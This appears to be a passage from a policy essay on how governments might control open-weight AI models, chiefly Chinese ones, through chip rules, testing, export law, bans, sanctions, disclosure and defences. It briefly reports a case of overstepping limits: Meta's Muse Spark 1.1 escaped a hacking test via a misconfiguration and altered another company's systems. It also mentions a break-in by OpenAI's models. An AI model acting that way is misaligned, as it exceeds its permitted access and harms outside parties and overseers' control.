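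The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator in Malaysia that starts renting H100s to a Chinese developer may need a licence even if it bought the chips legally years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a Chinese company can't easily avoid it by using a foreign partner.

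The US can enforce this against foreign operators because they want to keep buying American chips. It has much less power over chips inside China, including smuggled ones and those made by Huawei. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. If those chips are in China, a rule about foreign data centres will not stop Moonshot from using them.

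A developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would work fairly well for running a finished model, because each site can serve different customers. Training is harder to split across sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule should therefore delay new Chinese models more than it limits the use of existing ones.

The legal basis for the rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It then backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the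 power to impose the whole rule. The department says some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023.

Chip controls affect both open and closed models, but they do nothing about weights that are already public. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that chip controls can delay progress but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Moonshot fears waiting a year or more between major models, which suggests the delay could be substantial.

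### American tests before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this programme to require a licence for publishing a model, and it doesn't distinguish between open and closed weights.

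That distinction came in a framework that officials described to AI companies on August 4. News reports seemed to differ on which models it exempted. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times said that Chinese open-weight models would not face tests. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, said the same of American ones. The headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, didn't specify a country.

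Ramkumar's account resolves the apparent conflict by describing which models the framework covers. The government asks for a model only if it is American, closed and state-of-the-art at hacking, so open-weight models are exempt whichever country they come from. The account relies on people familiar with the meeting because the White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Xinhua reports that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

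MacCarthy (2026) uses Meta's models to argue against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a hacking test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should excuse the newer model from the same testing. However, Meta might not have had to submit either version, because Ramkumar's sources doubted that its models were advanced enough.

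The exemption seems backwards because an open-weight release cannot be undone. Officials can still act against a closed model after launch, but testing before publication is their last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model.

The exemption makes more sense if open models remain less capable than closed ones the government has already tested, because a new open model's abilities would then rarely be a surprise. But even a familiar ability can add danger when people can use it without a provider's safeguards. Once a model's weights are public, officials can test it without its developer's help, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They can warn people about what they find, but they can't undo the release.

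Officials also disagree about how formal the system should be. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it completed its own process, according to The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, that would give companies a large say in safety reviews.

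Blocking a release would be a much stronger step than testing. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* would reserve it for cases where rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard takes into account that a release cannot be undone, but it puts a heavy burden of proof on the government. Officials might meet that burden in biology, where the harm could be enormous and a vaccine could take years, but they would struggle to meet it for a model that only makes phishing emails more convincing.

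### European and Chinese rules

The European Union has compulsory rules for the most powerful open models. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

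The rule of thumb used earlier for China's draft export controls gives an idea of which models this covers. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would cross the European threshold after training on:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. It has not disclosed the figure for K3, but K3 would need only slightly more data than K2 to reach the threshold.

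Some of these duties are hard to apply to open weights. For example, a developer can't report an incident it never hears about. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this difficulty and therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on a model, as Özcan and colleagues explain. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, this could end only the official download.

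The EU has the most influence over developers that earn money in Europe. The French company Mistral, for instance, has customers and staff there and reportedly committed to the Code. A Chinese start-up with little European income could accept being shut out of the market. Europeans might still find its weights on a site outside the EU.

Chinese officials can order a developer in Beijing not to publish a model, which European and American officials can't do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities. China's draft export controls would add a point at which officials could stop a release, although the promised automatic licences suggest that they don't intend to stop many.

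### How US export law treats published weights

American export law generally exempts technology and software that are already public. Broadly, something counts as "published" when anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. A US company that posts weights on these terms doesn't need a licence for each foreigner who downloads them. The government can't sensibly require one only for downloads from China, because someone in a third country could forward the file.

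In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export control specifically on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, limited it to "advanced closed-weight" models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau believed that no such models existed yet.

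Closed models were also exempt from this control if they had been trained with less computing than the most powerful published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. This followed from the idea of marginal risk, since controlling a closed model achieves little if a foreign government can download a stronger one. But one careless release could also have loosened the controls on every other developer.

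The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, as part of the new rule on rented chips. In June it had instead restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending the company a letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use them. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), treating access to a model as an export is new. The letter worked because Anthropic still held the only authorised copies.

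It also showed the limits of restricting one country's closed models. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware in any country. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that the power to switch off American AI overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as their foreign customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports his remarks and notes that Chinese models carry their own legal risks for American businesses.

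Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce risk at the right "chokepoints", though they can't restore a developer's control over weights it has published. The US has such a chokepoint in advanced chips, because a Chinese developer needs thousands of them and few companies can supply them. It has no comparable control over published weights, because volunteers can copy them.

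An earlier article in Just Security makes a similar case against export controls on open models. It expects the controls to be porous and to disrupt innovation, and proposes instead that developers release each model in a way that fits its risks. This approach would also address domestic misuse, which export controls don't.

### Free speech

A US law against publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone publishes. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to post the source code of an encryption program. An appeals court sided with him in 1999, ruling two to one that his code was speech. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before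 the rehearing.

Weights may differ from source code, which programmers read to learn one another's ideas. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, so a court could treat the weights as part of a machine. But researchers study weights and publish modified ones to demonstrate their findings, which makes weights look more like scientific communication.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The US Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship, when it required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and give film-makers a prompt hearing in court. Under a similar system for AI, the government could delay a release for a fixed period while it tested the model, but would then have to persuade a judge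 to block publication.

These protections would slow the government down, but the delay would do only modest harm if the government could keep the weights private in the meantime. If the delay proved wrongful, a judge could still allow publication, but no court can make the weights private again after a wrongful release.

### Download sites and cloud hosts

Once weights are public, a government can most easily regulate the companies that distribute them or run them for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to prevent misuse. A company that runs an open model for customers can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, just as the provider of a closed model can. A law requiring these measures would leave the model available to ordinary customers, unlike a ban.

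Rules for hosts would work better for large models than for small ones. Most people can use K3.1 Pro only through a host, so the rules would cover most of its users. PrismML's Ternary Bonsai is 5.9 GB and runs on a laptop without a host.

Current rules leave a gap for companies that rent out bare servers. The November chip rule requires suppliers to find out whether foreign data centres check who owns their customers, but not which weights those customers load. Governments could require this as well, but cloud companies would then have to inspect their customers' private work, and businesses rent their own servers partly to avoid that.

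Download sites can remove a model or refuse to accept it. Removal affects people who find models through a familiar site and rarely look elsewhere. It has less effect on people who already know which model they want, as the copies of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

### Procurement bans and sanctions

A government can always decide what it buys. On October 1, 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software that relies on them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes this bill and a similar proposal in the Senate's annual defence bill. The Senate proposal names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

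The defence bill would also cover derivative models, so a contractor couldn't avoid it by renaming Kimi or compressing its weights. A model would count as a derivative if the contractor had made it by fine-tuning a banned model, merging the banned model with another or training a new model on its answers.

This definition could cover models that are only partly Chinese. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the Pentagon might have to avoid Composer 2 even though an American company retrained and runs it. DeepSeek also trained versions of Meta's Llama on answers from its R1 model. Those versions started with American weights, but their developer and much of their later training were Chinese.

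Enforcement would depend heavily on what suppliers disclose. Investigators used public configuration files to identify DeepSeek V3 inside Rakuten's model, but a contractor can keep its files private. The contractor may not even know which models were used to train the one it bought. The government has had trouble even with its own systems. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

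A procurement ban can protect government data and systems from any faults in a Chinese model. It also affects private business indirectly, because a company that sells to both the Pentagon and the public may find it cheaper to use one approved model for all its customers.

Sanctions would target the developers. The Commerce Department could put Moonshot on its Entity List, and anyone sending the company goods or technology covered by US export law would then need a licence. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 24, 2026) that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Zhou found in October that the administration had not listed any of the model developers over distillation.

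Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips and might deter American hosts from signing contracts with it. It would not by itself make existing copies of Kimi illegal to use. Sanctions could therefore punish a developer or slow its next model, but they would do very little to control a model it has already released.

### Making companies disclose Chinese models

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The plan was meant to discourage companies from relying on the models without banning them. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, according to the Reuters story published in the Hindustan Times, but it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

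Airbnb would be one of the companies affected because it uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. It told Reuters that it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

A simple "Chinese model" label would apply both to a company that sends customers' messages to a server in China and to one that runs Qwen on its own machines, though only the first gives the Chinese developer its customers' data. A more useful notice would name the model, the kind of work it does and the company hosting it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports disclosure, points out that some risks remain even when American companies host the models themselves. These include slanted answers and hidden behaviour in the weights, so a model's origin is still worth knowing.

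Disclosure could also give researchers a starting point for measuring private use of Chinese models, which nobody has counted well. Companies' notices would not cover attackers or companies that don't know what is inside the software they buy, and having to disclose would give companies a new reason not to ask.

### What a national ban would do

Some US officials have considered going further and restricting Chinese open-weight models. The table covers a hypothetical US ban on using foreign open-weight models, assuming that the government enforces it against companies in the US and that other countries don't join.

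| User | A model that runs on a laptop | A model as large as K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Stops using it | Stops using it |
| Curious American without a copy | Has to look harder for one | Loses access through American hosts |
| American criminal with a copy | Can carry on | Needs a server whose owner doesn't check |
| Hacking group abroad | Can carry on | Can carry on with a foreign host |

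Critics such as the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, conclude that the ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, who are the people least likely to attack anyone. The ban would also take models away from defenders. Under the ban, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in by OpenAI's models.

MacCarthy agrees that banning all open models is a terrible idea, but he wants to ban individual models that fail a safety assessment. He thinks critics exaggerate how easily criminals would get a banned model. Most people would need a site such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company, and the US can give orders to both. A banned model would still circulate in the same places as stolen credit cards and other illegal goods, where ordinary users rarely go.

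He compares this with gun control, which many governments consider worthwhile although some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because each illegal gun has to be obtained separately, while one illegal file can be copied a million times. His other example, child abuse imagery, is closer. The law hasn't eliminated it, but reputable sites remove it and people risk prison by sharing it. A ban on a dangerous model could similarly reduce casual misuse, which might matter a great deal for an image generator that anyone can use to make fake nudes of a classmate. It would matter less for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because one determined group with one copy could be enough.

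A ban also looks more effective if its purpose is to reduce dependence on China. The House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash are worried about lawful companies, which would comply with a ban. But moving from K3.1 Pro to Fable 5.1 could cost a heavy user millions of dollars more a year, though an American open-weight model could reduce that. Since China can't switch off the copies a company already has, a ban on all foreign models is an expensive way to deal with a threat that mostly concerns future versions and sensitive systems.

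### An agreement with China

The most dangerous gap in any national rule is that developers in other countries don't have to follow it. MacCarthy therefore wants the US and China to cooperate on testing for a few shared dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He notes that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. In August 2026, he hoped this cooperation would start with the AI safety talks due to begin in September.

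Governments could agree to test their own developers' most capable models before anyone published the weights. The Chinese government can order a Chinese developer such as Moonshot to delay a release, which the US government cannot do. An agreement would be easier to check for open models than for closed ones, because American researchers could download a Chinese model and compare their results with what China had reported. They would find any cheating only after the release, but the risk of being caught might still discourage it.

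MacCarthy also argues that the US gave up leverage when it exempted open models from its own reviews. If every model had to pass a test before its developer could sell it in America, Chinese companies would have a reason to support common standards. The risk of losing American sales would put more pressure on Moonshot, which wants contracts with large American hosts, than on a developer that gives its weights away under the MIT licence and earns nothing directly from most American users.

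Even for a narrow agreement, both sides would have to decide what result is bad enough to stop a release. They might find that easier for biological weapons, which threaten both countries and have little commercial value, than for hacking, which both governments do.

### Paying for American open models

Governments can also try to replace foreign models instead of restricting them. They could pay for training or computing time on the condition that the developer publishes the resulting model. This would give companies more choice and reduce their dependence on China. It wouldn't make the models safer, since an attacker can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

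The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would not require a direct subsidy. The leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk assessment.

These models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the developers' most valuable secrets. The institute believes some models could meet all these conditions but admits that the range may be narrow. In some fields, there could be no such models. If the best Chinese model is already dangerously good at hacking, an American developer can match it only by publishing an equally dangerous model. The government would then have to decide whether competition was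 worth the added risk.

Private companies already fund some of this work. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. At half a byte each, its weights would take about 250 GB and fit on a single Nvidia B300, which would make it much cheaper to run than K3.1 Pro. A subsidy would add most by funding work that companies like Nvidia have little to gain from, such as models for neglected languages or regular updates to a model that small businesses rely on.

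### Preparing defences

Governments can also prepare for attackers to have these models. Better defences work whether an attacker uses a released copy that nobody can recall, a stolen model or a model from a country that has signed no agreement. They don't require the Chinese government's consent or a decision about free speech.

Trump's June order told the Treasury and other departments to set up, within 30 days, a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which fixes should go out first. The order also told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

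AISI estimates that open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones in hacking, and these measures could make better use of that time. If the government also gets access to a new closed model up to 30 days before outside partners do, it can start looking for software flaws that much earlier. The extra time would help most if officials used it to get fixes written for software that hospitals and utilities depend on.

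Truth on the Market argues that export controls have failed and recommends spreading defensive tools instead. But the two can support each other. If chip controls delay a Chinese model by six months, defenders have six more months to prepare, though the delay is largely wasted unless they use it.

Defence is much harder in the fields where having a copy of the model helps defenders least. In biology, governments would need to fund vaccine research, disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA years before an attack. Governments can also make sites remove fake sexual images quickly and help police deal with the volume, but by then the victim has already suffered some of the harm.

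Even in cybersecurity, a small clinic may have nobody to install updates, and its software may be too old to receive them. Unlike a ban on Kimi, paying someone to replace that software would also protect the clinic from attackers who already have a copy of the model.
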